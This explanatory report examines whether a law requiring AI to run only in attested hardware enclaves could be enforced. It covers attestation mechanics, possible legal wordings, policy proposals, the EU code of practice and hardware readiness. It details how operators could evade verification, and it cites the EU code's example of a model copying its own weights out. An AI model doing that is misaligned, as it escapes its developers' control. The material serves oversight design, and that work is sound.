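# Requiring AI to run only in attested hardware enclaves: could such a law be enforced, and what would it cost?

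## What is an attested enclave?

An attested enclave is a protected area of a computer that hides its contents from the people who run the machine and can prove to an outsider which software it started with. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, and use the term "confidential computing" for working inside one. The technique developed in cloud computing, where customers wanted to rent machines without having to trust the provider. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing with them, and an administrator with enough access can then copy them. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presents enclaves as a way to protect data during computation in fields such as finance, healthcare and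 government.

A law could put the same hardware to a different use by requiring some or all AI systems to run only in enclaves. A regulator would then have evidence from the chip about the software on a machine, not only the company's word.

### Models, machines and the parties

A trained AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. By mid-2025, the largest models had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Training is the long computation that sets the weights. Inference is using the finished model to produce outputs, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Both run mainly on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs that perform the same few operations on many numbers at once.

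To run a model, the prompt, the weights and the answer normally all have to be present in readable form somewhere. An enclave leaves them readable but restricts who can access them. Cryptographic alternatives exist, but they take a lot of computation. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at full scale. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that it slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

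Several parties have a stake in that restriction. The developer builds the model and the software around it, the operator controls the machines, and the user sends prompts. A developer that rents machines from a cloud company wants to hide its weights from the operator, while the user may want to hide prompts from both. The verifier checks the evidence from the hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's vocabulary for the subject. It distinguishes the verifier from the "relying party", which acts on the verifier's verdict, for instance by handing over a secret. It also gives a role to the manufacturer that vouches for the device. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

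Under a mandate, the roles would be the same but the interests would differ. A regulator or an auditor would be a verifier, and the company under scrutiny might be both developer and operator, with its own data centre. Commercial enclaves mostly protect a customer's secrets from the operator, whereas a regulator would rely on them for trustworthy evidence about the operator.

### Inside the processor

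One example is AMD's SEV-SNP, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe in detail in *AMD SEV-SNP*. A cloud server usually runs many virtual machines, each of which acts as a complete computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates and schedules them, and in an ordinary server it can also read and change everything they hold. SEV-SNP turns a virtual machine into an enclave by preventing the hypervisor from reading or changing the machine's contents, though the hypervisor still creates and schedules it. Intel's equivalent is TDX. Intel's older SGX protects a single application rather than a whole virtual machine, so the enclave contains less software that could go wrong, but programs have to be written specifically for it.

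Hardware on the chip encrypts the enclave's memory. A small separate processor, the Secure Processor, generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into encryption engines on the path to memory. The hypervisor never has the key. The engines encrypt all data bound for the enclave's private memory before it leaves the chip. When the virtual machine pauses, the chip also encrypts the contents of the virtual machine's registers.

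Encryption alone does not isolate an enclave. The hypervisor still controls which physical memory each address maps to, so it could swap two encrypted pages, or restore an old copy of one, even though it cannot read them. AMD's chips therefore keep a table of which pages belong to which virtual machine and check it on each relevant memory access. Tampering causes a fault that the enclave can catch.

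While the enclave starts up, the Secure Processor also computes a measurement of its contents. This is a cryptographic hash: a short number, here 384 bits long, calculated from the data in such a way that any change to the data produces a different number, and nobody can in practice construct other data that give the same one. The Secure Processor builds it up page by page. If *D* is the running value, each new page updates it like this:

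*D*(new) = SHA-384( *D*(old), SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions )

Each step includes the previous step's result, so the final value depends on the pages' contents, locations and order. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the start-up firmware, the core of the operating system, the first bundle of files, the start-up options and the processor's initial state.

A measurement is of little use unless an outsider can tell where it came from. During manufacture, AMD fuses secrets into each chip, and no software is supposed to be able to read them. These secrets are the chip's root key, the basis for its identity and for trust in everything it signs. The chip combines them with the version numbers of its current firmware to derive a signing key, so each chip has its own signing key, which changes when the firmware is updated. AMD issues a certificate for each signing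 key, and a short chain of signatures links that certificate to AMD's own master key.

An attestation is a report of about a kilobyte that the Secure Processor signs with this key. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the launch settings, usually an identifier for the chip, and 64 bytes that the software in the enclave can set to any value.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. For SEV-SNP, it includes AMD's silicon and firmware and the software inside the enclave. It excludes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's management tools. The verifier also has to trust AMD's handling of its master keys. Asad and colleagues write that the design "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one", which seems fair. The design also assumes that whoever houses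 the machine will not physically attack the chip. That assumption is awkward when the regulated company houses the machine.

### Joining an accelerator to the enclave

Large models need accelerators, which are separate devices outside the processor's protected memory. To address this, NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the system by watching its parts communicate. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explains that the GPU has to be paired with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor.

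*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the virtual machine and the GPU establish a secure connection. The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU, which then loads only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The GPU's driver, running inside the virtual machine, then performs a Diffie-Hellman exchange with that firmware. Each side combines its own secret with a public value sent by the other, and both get the same key, which an eavesdropper cannot work out. The GPU then produces its own attestation, signed with a key derived from an identity burned into it at the factory. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can set that mark, but according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), users can also set it by hand, so an outside verifier has reason to check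 the GPU's attestation rather than rely on the mark.

From then on, data passing between the two chips is encrypted. The GPU cannot read the enclave's private memory, so the driver encrypts each item and puts it in ordinary shared memory, in an area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it internally. Results return the same way. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both ends keep a running count, so an old message sent again fails to decrypt. This protects the weights, prompts and outputs, as well as the programs and commands sent to the GPU. An operator watching the connection can still see when data moves and how much. On newer machines, the link hardware can do the encryption itself, without the buffer, if the processor, GPU and firmware all support it.

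Data has to be readable inside the GPU, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. In confidential mode, the GPU instead protects the data by restricting access. It disables its debugging port and the performance counters that could leak information, and it blocks remote-management tools from reaching a customer's data.

A frontier model usually needs several GPUs, which exchange data constantly over a fast link called NVLink. Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic, which the previous generation, Hopper, leaves unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server with eight Blackwell GPUs and an Intel processor that encrypts the command channel, the NVLink traffic and bulk copies between the processor and the GPUs. Anyone verifying that server has to check Intel's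 report and NVIDIA's together, since the processor or a GPU could expose the weights if it were not what it seemed.

Some accelerators have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the processor's hardware, or the hypervisor, lets only the enclave communicate with the accelerator. They call this "not airtight" because data travels between the chips unencrypted.

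### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a developer rents a server with an AMD processor and one NVIDIA GPU. The model's weights sit in the operator's storage as an encrypted file. To keep the example short, assume the verifier also holds the key to that file.

Before anyone switches the server on, the developer assembles the approved software, and the verifier calculates the measurement that this exact software should produce, called the reference value. This works only if the same source code always compiles to the same bytes. A date stamp inside one file is enough to change the measurement.

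1. The operator starts the virtual machine. The Secure Processor measures each page as it loads and fixes the final value.
2. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
3. Software in the enclave generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the nonce together with the public key, places the hash in the 64 free bytes and requests a report. The Secure Processor signs one.
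4. The machine returns the report and the public key, along with the GPU's report.
5. The verifier checks all of it, as set out below.
6. If everything passes, the verifier encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave has the private key that opens the message.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights, passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection and begins to answer prompts.

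The last two steps depend on key release, the practice of handing over a decryption key only after an enclave has passed attestation. Each check in step 5 blocks a particular kind of cheating:

| The verifier checks | Without this check |
|---|---|
| AMD's certificates, against a copy of the master certificate already on file, and AMD's list of revoked ones | Anyone could sign a report with a home-made key |
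| The signature on the report | The operator could edit a genuine report |
| The firmware versions, against a minimum | The chip could be running firmware with known holes |
| The launch settings, including that debugging is off | The operator could look into the enclave with debugging tools |
| The measurement, against the reference value | The machine could be running other software |
| The 64 bytes, against the nonce and the public key | The operator could replay an old report, or swap in a public key of its own and receive the weights' key |
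| The GPU's report, against NVIDIA's certificates and reference values | The weights could go to an unprotected accelerator |

Real systems often divide the verifier's job among several services. In the demonstration by Bartock and colleagues, which uses an Intel processor, an attestation service run by Intel examines the report and issues a token. The enclave sends the token to a key broker, which compares the token's values with stored reference values. A key-management system then applies its own policy before releasing anything. A regulator could in principle fill any of these roles, and holding a key would give it far more power than receiving copies of reports. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs the weights.

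### If one line of the software changes

Suppose the approved software contains a line that records every prompt for later audit, and the operator deletes that line and rebuilds the program. Some of the program's bytes change, so the hash of the page that holds them changes too. That changes the running value and every value after it, and the final measurement bears no visible relation to the reference value.

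The altered software still runs. The chip measures it and signs a genuine report, so the checks on certificates, signature and firmware all succeed, but the measurement does not match the reference value. The verifier then withholds the key, and the weights stay encrypted. AMD offers an optional lock. The software's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor aborts any launch that does not match. Ordinarily, though, the chip allows the launch, and whoever holds the key refuses to release it. A failed check therefore does not stop anyone who already has a readable copy of the weights, including a developer that trained the model outside an enclave and, for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights.

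Deleting an audit log and applying a security patch both change the measurement, and the new value doesn't show which change was made. Using a new compiler version or loading the same pages in a different order also changes it. Verifiers therefore have to issue a new reference value for each approved release or accept any software signed by an approved publisher.

The launch measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch, so it would miss the deleted line if that line were in a file the enclave read from disk later. Careful designers therefore have the measured software check everything it loads after launch, for example against a hash of the whole disk. Model weights are normally loaded after launch too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many different models, but the measurement then identifies only that program, not the model. To know which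 model is running, a verifier needs something more, such as a loader that accepts only weights with a particular hash.

### What an attestation establishes

A report that passes every check establishes that a genuine chip from the named maker signed it, that the chip had a known version of its firmware, and that the enclave started with the software that matches the measurement. These guarantees depend on the root key staying secret. Asad and colleagues describe an attack that extracted the secret behind the signing keys from an older generation of AMD chips, which was enough to forge reports. The measurement also covers only the software present at launch, so it doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a bug in that software.

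Attestation doesn't show whether the software is any good, because a program with a back door can be measured just as precisely as a clean one. Human inspectors and their tools are needed to read the source code, decide whether it does what the law requires, and confirm that it compiles to the measured bytes.

An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. A company could submit valid reports from a hundred servers while running unapproved models on a thousand others. The operator can prevent an enclave from sending its report, and a regulator cannot tell from a missing report whether the server is broken, switched off or doing forbidden work. Assurance that the attested work is all the AI work being done is called completeness, and a regulator would have to get it by means other than the enclave.

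## What would the law say, and who has asked for it?

A law requiring enclaves could serve three aims: preventing the theft of model weights, proving that a company runs the model and safeguards it declared, and letting the state stop a system. The same hardware can help with all three, but the legal duties would differ, mainly in who approves the software and who holds the decryption key.

### Three aims

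A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and an enclave makes copying harder. Because theft hurts the developer, a law meant to prevent it could trust the developer to choose sound software and protect the key. The law would still need to specify whether it protects the model, users' data or both, since a company could protect one without the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two as separate aspects of confidential inference.

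When the aim is to prove what a company is running, the company itself may have a motive to cheat. It could pass a safety test with one model and serve a cheaper one, or turn off a filter that annoys customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes it as an unsolved problem that a developer could not guarantee to outsiders that it had deployed the model it had made safe. Someone other than the company therefore has to decide which software complies.

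*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a proof. The developer sends an encrypted model into an enclave and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's material. Software in the enclave hashes everything it receives, runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes to the score. Another enclave serves the model to the public. It loads the weights only if their hash matches the published statement, and it attaches an attestation to each answer, so a user who receives a harmful answer can show a regulator which audited model produced it.

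The design also lets a developer audit a compressed copy of a model and serve the full one. In the prototype, a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and a less compressed version scored 58.9%, though the two also differed in how much text they could take in at once. A law would have to specify whether an audit of one version covers the other.

Someone other than the operator can stop an AI system only by controlling something it cannot run without. The Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated one way to do this in 2023. A model's owner leased it to a borrower, who ran it inside an Intel enclave on their own machines. The enclave hid the weights, reported how much the borrower used the model, and contained an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The institute did not consider the prototype ready for use, because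 it ran on ordinary processors and needed protection against some hardware attacks.

In that demonstration, the model's owner controlled whether it could run. A regulator facing a frontier developer has a harder problem, because it may need to stop the owner, who may have a readable copy of the weights. A stop rule would need an outside key holder, some control over copies, and keys or permissions that expire. Without expiry, an enclave that already has its key can keep running after the key holder decides it should stop.

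### Three ways to word the duty

Suppose the law applies to a defined set of "covered" models. Legislators could write the duty in at least these ways:

- Genuine-enclave rule: nobody may run a covered model outside a genuine, attested enclave.
- Approved-software rule: nobody may run a covered model except in an attested enclave whose measurement matches an approved reference value.
- Encrypted-weights rule: the weights of a covered model must stay encrypted until an enclave has passed attestation and received the key.

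| Event | Genuine enclave | Approved software | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud administrator tries to read weights from memory | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A thief copies the stored file | Not addressed | Not addressed | The file is useless without the key |
| The company deletes a safety filter | Allowed | Caught, if the filter is part of the measured software | Depends on the key holder's conditions |
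| The company swaps in another model | Allowed | Caught, if the approval includes the weights' hash | Depends on the key holder's conditions |
| The developer runs a readable copy on ordinary servers | Illegal, but possible | Illegal, but possible | Illegal, but possible |
| The state wants to stop the model | No technical means | It can withdraw approval, but the company has to obey | It can withhold the key, if it holds the key |

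The genuine-enclave rule is the easiest to administer because an inspector can ignore the software measurement and check only the chip, its firmware and its settings. That would catch a company that used accelerators without a confidential mode or left debugging on. But the rule would also permit a program that decrypts the weights inside a genuine enclave and then writes them to an ordinary disk. It would do almost nothing for safety, and it would protect against theft only as well as the developer's own software does.

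An approved-software rule would exclude that program if reviewers spotted the offending code. The measurement of a generic loading program doesn't identify the model, so the approval also has to cover the hash of the weights. Each round of fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) then needs a new entry on the list. If a safeguard such as a filter runs outside the enclave on an ordinary server, the operator can disconnect it without changing the measurement, unless the approved software is written to stop answering when the filter is missing.

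Somebody also has to maintain the list. If a regulator must approve every release, an urgent security patch has to wait for approval. Letting developers approve their own releases would avoid that delay, but the rule would then provide little more than a public record of what they ran, which could still be useful after an accident.

An advantage of the encrypted-weights rule is that an operator that fails the conditions cannot use the weights, so enforcement doesn't depend on an inspector discovering the breach. But passing attestation means little unless the law specifies who sets the conditions, because a developer that holds its own key can release it to any software it likes. A developer that trained the model outside an enclave may also have kept a readable copy. The law could order it to delete such copies, but attestation cannot show that none remain.

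To guard against theft of the weights, legislators could use the encrypted-weights rule and leave the key with the developer. To get proof of what is running, they would need the approved-software rule, extended to cover the weights. To be able to stop a system, they would need to require encrypted weights and short-lived keys held by a regulator, or by several parties who must act together. A statute with all three aims would have to combine these duties, and the last is by far the most intrusive.

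### Four test cases

The choice of covered models matters as much as the wording. Frontier developers run their newest and least tested models in internal research, which a law triggered by release to customers would not cover. Covering that research would be difficult because researchers constantly change their code and often need to examine a model's weights and internal activity directly. An encrypted-weights rule could accommodate them by allowing keys for a research environment where staff can run experiments but can't export the weights. The approved-software rule fits research badly, since approving an environment where staff may run any code is close to approving any code.

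A public chatbot is the easiest case. The company runs a few programs on many similar servers, its software goes through planned releases, and users and auditors have reasons to check it. All the wordings of the law could apply, but only the approved-software rule would give users evidence about which model was answering them.

A hospital that runs a small model on its own server to draft discharge letters might want an enclave to protect patients' privacy, but thieves have little reason to want the weights. Under an encrypted-weights rule, the hospital could also depend on an outside key service, and if that service failed, staff might lose the tool the next time the server restarted. A size threshold would exempt the hospital from such a rule. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superhuman AI, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes reporting requirements for models trained with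 more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or run at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. His chapter *How to not build AGI* equates that speed very roughly with 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or 100 of the newer B200s, worth about $5 million.

Such a threshold needs a careful definition, because a chip can do several times more operations per second on 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Aguirre concedes that as chips get faster, a fixed limit would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps individual GPUs.

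A universal mandate would be hardest to enforce against a student running a downloaded model on a laptop. The laptop probably has no suitable enclave, and other people already have readable copies of the weights. A ban would outlaw an ordinary act that no technical measure could prevent. Legislators could exempt open-weight models altogether, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, because the weights are already public. But the exemption would also let a company run the same weights on thousands of accelerators with every safeguard removed. Aguirre opposes exempting open-weight models from any safety criteria and would have regulators assume that users will remove whatever guardrails they can.

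A threshold based on computing power, regardless of where the weights came from, would exempt the student and the hospital but still cover the large cluster. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly consider it more feasible and more desirable for hardware rules in general to target the handful of frontier developers than the many start-ups and academics who use AI chips. By their figures, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

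### Who has come close to proposing it?

No jurisdiction is known to require AI systems to run only in attested enclaves. The best-known proposals in this area would not require it either. Some would impose a different duty, and others would impose none.

Aguirre's proposal comes closest to a mandate. He wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, and of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence unless their developers can show that they are safe. He would start by capping training at 10²⁷ operations and running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies would at first report good-faith estimates of how much computing they use every quarter, and eventually have to attach cryptographically attested figures to each output.

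The essay's appendixes show one way the United States could begin. Makers of AI chips would have to meet requirements for their hardware and the software that drives it. Any high-speed cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive usage data and requests for more computation. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chips, although Aguirre also suggests requiring signatures from several governors. Systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need, among other things, a "non-removable killswitch" before deployment.

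These duties would be binding, but they do not include a duty to use enclaves. The permission system depends on how much computing a cluster does, and Aguirre sees it as an advantage that overseers would need no direct access to data or models. A governor could stop a cluster without knowing what it was running, which serves the aim of stopping systems but would not by itself prove that a declared safeguard was switched on.

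In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple ask for funding for a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. The programme would develop a prototype that goes beyond today's enclaves by putting a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and its data, inside a casing that wipes the secrets and disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Industry would then build its own versions to open specifications.

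Ammann and Dalrymple describe uses that cover all three aims. The hardware could protect weights, attest that a model had passed an evaluation, or block training above a certain size without a valid licence. They come closest to proposing a mandate when they suggest selling AI chips with these protections abroad, alongside AI models that run only on such hardware. A government could make that a condition of export, but they do not call for a general requirement on AI companies at home.

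Related work treats compulsory controls as options for later. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), on the same type of hardware, lists mandatory licences for running certain computations among the policies the hardware could make possible. O'Gara and colleagues want research now so that governments have the tools if they choose to use them. They would consider licensing if the risks warranted it or the chip owners were less trusted. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), US Representative Bill Foster described a bill that would make high-end chips able to prove their location but would only call for a study of time-limited licences for them.

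Schnabl and colleagues make the most modest legal suggestion. In a policy brief attached to their paper, they write that future legislation "might consider explicitly endorsing or encouraging such techniques". They argue that attested audits let developers prove claims without handing over model weights, and shift the cost of auditing from regulators to developers. A law could follow this advice by accepting an attested audit as good evidence of compliance while leaving companies free to offer other evidence. That would encourage companies to use enclaves for audits without banning them from running AI elsewhere.

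### The European Union's code of practice

The EU mentions attested hardware enclaves in an official text. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to secure them, and in July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help them comply. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to preventing unauthorised access to unreleased model weights while they are in use by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments".

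The code commits signatories to attested enclaves but leaves them considerable room to avoid using them. Besides the words "as appropriate", it lets a signatory depart from a listed measure if it achieves the same objective another way and justifies the choice in its report to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories may also phase in the measures as models become more capable. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if at least one downloadable model is more capable, and the commitment ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A company can also decline to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, and the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

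The clause on enclaves serves the first of the three aims. Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies the attackers it intends to resist. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They must also include insiders, and the code's examples are disgruntled employees, senior management and a model that copies its own weights out. An enclave offers little protection against executives who can order their staff to release the key.

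Under the security commitment, a signatory gives the AI Office a written description of its protections. It does not have to send attestations, let a regulator hold keys, or seek approval for its software. A developer could therefore comply fully with the enclave clause without any public authority acting as a verifier. The code sets safety duties elsewhere, but it does not require companies to use enclaves to prove that they fulfil them.

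### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some companies are building the tools for an encrypted-weights rule without being required to. In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, says it is meant for model builders whose customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure the customers control. The weights travel encrypted, and the builder signs the conditions under which a key broker may unlock them.

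The broker releases the key in much the same way as in the earlier example. If the builder requires it, the broker checks the GPU's attestation as well as the processor's. The builder can withdraw access if the conditions change.

A regulator could use this format to write its own conditions. As released, though, the format lets the builder set the conditions. This gives the builder power over the customer but would not stop the builder from running its own model without safeguards.

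OPAQUE reports that the exchange worked on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Reviewers need identical builds to match source code to a measurement.

The public demonstration establishes much less. It runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU, so a builder who passes them all still has to test the actual machine. Even on real hardware, as Pogorelec points out, a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has already extracted the key from the chip. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved that problem and refers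 users to the published research on physical attacks.

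## How much of today's AI hardware could comply?

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs could meet a law requiring enclaves today, if the servers around them also support enclaves. Most other AI accelerators could comply only if regulators accepted a weaker substitute. To comply fully, an accelerator needs a confidential mode, its own attestation, and protected links to the other chips running the same model.

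| Accelerator | Confidential mode | Attests itself | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes | Yes | NVLink unencrypted |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes | Yes | NVLink encrypted |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Yes | Yes | Encrypted across a 72-GPU rack |
| Google TPU (Trillium, Ironwood) | No, but Google offers a hardened platform | Google's platform attests the workload | Encrypted between servers in Google's private AI service |
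| Google TPU 8tx | Announced, not yet available | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon Trainium | No | No, only the server does | Unclear |
| AMD Instinct | Only through the server's processor | Unclear | Link to the processor encrypted, others unclear |
| Huawei Ascend | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### NVIDIA's chips

The first confidential mode on any GPU shipped in July 2023 with NVIDIA's Hopper, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an early 2026 survey of accelerators by elsiejang1. For servers with eight H100s or H200s, NVIDIA offers a Protected PCIe mode, which places all eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine.

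Having the right chip doesn't guarantee a supported server. Many Blackwell GPUs sit in Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, which join 72 GPUs to NVIDIA's own CPUs. NVIDIA apparently extended confidential computing to those racks only on 21 October 2026, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). On the same day NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a developer rent whole servers from a cloud company, manage its own software on them and keep its model hidden from that company. Frontier developers tend to fill whole machines, so this suits them better than renting virtual ones.

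Rubin, the newest generation, can't yet make up much of the installed base. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's partners would start selling it in the second half of 2026.

### Everyone else's

Google's TPUs are the hardest to classify. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, but that Google might add it to its roadmap if demand grew. Yet Google's technical brief describes a hardened platform for TPUs, starting with the Trillium generation, and calls its security "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform runs only attested workloads, and administrators cannot access those workloads.

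Both accounts can be right, because Google locks down the whole server but the TPU itself does not act as an enclave. Google both designs the chip and runs the machine, but there has been some outside scrutiny. The security firm NCC Group (2025) included the hardened platform in a 100-person-day review of Google's private AI service. Legislators would have to decide whether such a platform counts as an enclave.

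On 9 November 2026, Google's chief technologist announced the 8tx, a TPU for confidential inference (Vahdat 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google Cloud still lists it as "coming soon" in *Tensor Processing Units*. The 8tx uses the same silicon as Google's new training chip, the TPU 8t, but its host server has AMD processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google went from having no confidential TPU to announcing one in about 13 months, partly by changing the server around the chip.

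Amazon's Nitro system can check a server's software before anyone decrypts the weights, but its enclaves have covered only the main processor, not the Trainium accelerator. AMD's Instinct GPUs can join an AMD enclave over an encrypted and authenticated link, but elsiejang1 notes that the GPU has no enclave of its own, so its security depends on the processor's. VentureBeat reports that AMD's coming Helios rack prioritizes open standards, while NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component, but this doesn't prove that Helios lacks protection. It is unclear whether Huawei's Ascend chips have a confidential mode that an outside verifier could use, so the estimate below counts them as non-compliant.

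### Models spread over many chips

Gloria Z points out that frontier models are too large for a single enclave. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 of them, which means at least two eight-GPU servers. The GPUs also need memory for the text they are working on.

Each GPU holds a slice of the weights and exchanges intermediate results with the others for every word of output. An operator who added one unprotected GPU to the group could copy that GPU's slice and read whatever the other GPUs sent it. A verifier therefore has to check the reports from all 16 GPUs and both servers, and confirm that they came from the machines that will share the model. The servers also have to check each other and encrypt the network between them, as Google's private AI service does. When a GPU fails, its replacement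 must pass the same checks before it receives any weights.

Rack-scale protection removes much of this work. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Even if each GPU had no more memory than an H100, the rack would have 5.8 terabytes of GPU memory. A model with a few trillion weights could fit inside that domain, and its weights would not have to cross an ordinary network while it ran.

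A rack is still far too small for frontier training. Google Cloud advertises training clusters of up to a million TPUs and describes the confidential 8tx as suited to inference and small-scale training. Hopper's confidential mode does not support large-scale training either, and elsiejang1 wrote that Blackwell was only beginning to address the problem. Products already on sale could support a mandate for inference, but they would be much less help with one that also covered frontier training.

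### A rough estimate of the installed base

The chip makers do not publish running totals of installed accelerators by type. The shares below are therefore assumptions, not measurements, and they show mainly how far the answer depends on them. The calculation is:

compliant share = NVIDIA's share of installed computing power (Hopper and later) × fraction of that power in servers that support confidential mode

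| Case | NVIDIA's share | In supported servers | Could comply | If Google's hardened TPUs also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Middle | 60% | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| High | 70% | 95% | 67% | 87% |

The last column assumes that TPUs on the hardened platform provide 10%, 15% or 20% of the world's AI computing power. On these assumptions, between a quarter and two-thirds of installed computing power could comply on the law's first day under a strict definition of an enclave, and somewhat more under a loose one.

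The fraction in supported servers is probably the least certain input, since it also depends on the servers' processors. The estimate also depends heavily on the 72-GPU racks. If they held half of NVIDIA's installed power and their new support did not work at scale, the compliant share would fall by about half.

"Could comply" also means only that an owner could turn on confidential mode. The share of machines already using it is probably far smaller. A law with tougher standards could reduce the compliant share to almost nothing. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND said that enclaves for the most sensitive models should withstand physical attack. According to elsiejang1, RAND found that GPUs did not yet offer this protection.

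The share of hardware that could comply varies widely between companies, which a worldwide average doesn't show. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, so at first only part of its hardware could comply. Google runs Gemini on TPUs, so its compliance would depend almost entirely on whether regulators accepted the hardened platform. A law limited to the largest models would reduce the total amount of compliant hardware needed, but the developers of those models would still need it in the right data centres.

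### How long would replacement take?

In the middle case, 55% of installed power cannot comply. If 60% of newly made accelerators can comply, and companies use half of those to replace old machines and the rest for growth, replacing all the noncompliant hardware would require new production equal to 0.55 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.83 times everything installed today.

Production has been growing quickly, which shortens the wait. If the total computing power ever made doubles every *T* years, and nearly all of it is still in use, replacement takes:

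*T* × log₂(1 + 1.83) = 1.5 × *T* years

That is a year and a half if the total doubles every year, and three years if it doubles every two. With the same assumptions about new chips, the high case takes 1.1 to 2.2 years and the low case 1.8 to 3.6 years. These times would change considerably if makers of non-compliant chips redesigned them, or if companies refused to divert so much new hardware from growth.

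Letting companies use old chips until they wear out would cost them less but take longer. If accelerators last five years, the last non-compliant chip sold would stay in service for five years after its sale. A chipmaker starting from scratch could also need years to design a confidential mode. According to elsiejang1, NVIDIA began its research around 2019. The feature shipped about four years later.

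### AI services that already use enclaves

Several companies run AI models in enclaves because customers want privacy. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for a phone, and at first ran it only on Apple chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). The system there uses Intel's enclaves and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). It handles Apple's most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, with models that draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini.

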